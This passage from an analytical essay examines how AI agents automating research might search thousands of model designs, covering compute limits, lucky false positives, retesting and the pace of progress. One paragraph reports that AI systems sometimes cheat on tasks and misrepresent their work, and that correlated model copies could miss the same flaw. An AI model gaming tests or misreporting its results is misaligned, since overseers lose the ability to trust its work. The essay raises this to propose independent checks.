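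Other guesses vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making researchers about five times faster would double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's estimate implies that doubling the pace would require making them about 40 times faster. None of these figures comes from an experiment, and making each researcher faster isn't quite the same as adding more researchers.

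Agents also run on chips, so a laboratory that adds agents may have less compute left for testing their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute for running agents and the compute for experiments as separate inputs. Some theoretical work can't help settle the dispute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, leaves shortages of experimental and training compute out of its model.

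A shortage of compute could slow research as a whole without delaying one outstanding design, since a laboratory can test that design first. The shortage would mostly delay designs that look ordinary until a large test.

### Lucky winners in a mass search

Agents could test far more designs than people do, so more designs would look good by chance. Suppose they test only designs that are exactly as efficient as the old one, once each, with the same random error as in the earlier examples (a standard deviation of 0.1 in the base-10 logarithm of the multiplier). On average, the top scorer among 100 designs will score about 2.5 standard deviations too high and appear 1.8 times as efficient as the old design. Among 10,000, it will score about 3.9 standard deviations too high and appear 2.4 times as efficient. About 13 of the 10,000 will appear at least twice as efficient.

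The agents can fix this problem with only 4% more runs by retesting the best 100 designs four times each with fresh seeds. Averaging each design's four new runs halves the error, so the luckiest worthless design will show a gain of about 1.3-fold.

Keeping only the 100 top-scoring designs out of 10,000 is more likely to eliminate real improvements. The table shows the chance that a design survives this cut after one small test if nearly all its competitors are worthless.

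| True multiplier in the small test | Chance of reaching the best 1% |
|---|---|
| 10 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 1.4 | 19% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 0.8, growing to 8 in a frontier run | 0.05% |

The last row shows the growing-gain design from the earlier example. Testing more designs doesn't help the agents find it, because they would discard it 1,999 times out of 2,000.

Agents could find a breakthrough architecture by ranking designs on how their results change with scale. If they tested each design eight times at each of two sizes, as calculated earlier, the breakthrough would have about a 75% chance of ranking in the top 1%. Testing 10,000 designs this way would take a little under a fifth of the compute of a frontier run, and testing each of the 100 finalists at 10^24 operations would take another fifth. The calculation assumes that the worthless designs all have flat slopes, which is too optimistic.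 But a well-funded laboratory could afford such a search, and agents would supply the labor.

Cheating would be harder to deal with than luck. Chan and colleagues note that current AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. In a search through 10,000 designs, one that exploited a flaw in the test could beat every design that didn't, and it would pass every retest with the same flaw. Copies of the same model might also overlook the same mistake, so a laboratory would want people or a different model to rebuild the finalists from scratch.

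Faster research would change how much a delay matters. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation, if research kept its estimated returns and met no other bottleneck. At that pace, a tenfold gain in efficiency would be worth about four weeks of progress, compared with about nine months today, and would hardly stand out from the trend. But during a three-month frontier run, the field would make as much progress as it now makes in two and a half years, so the laboratory's other methods might be badly out of date before the run finished. The calculation leaves out bottlenecks such as these long runs.
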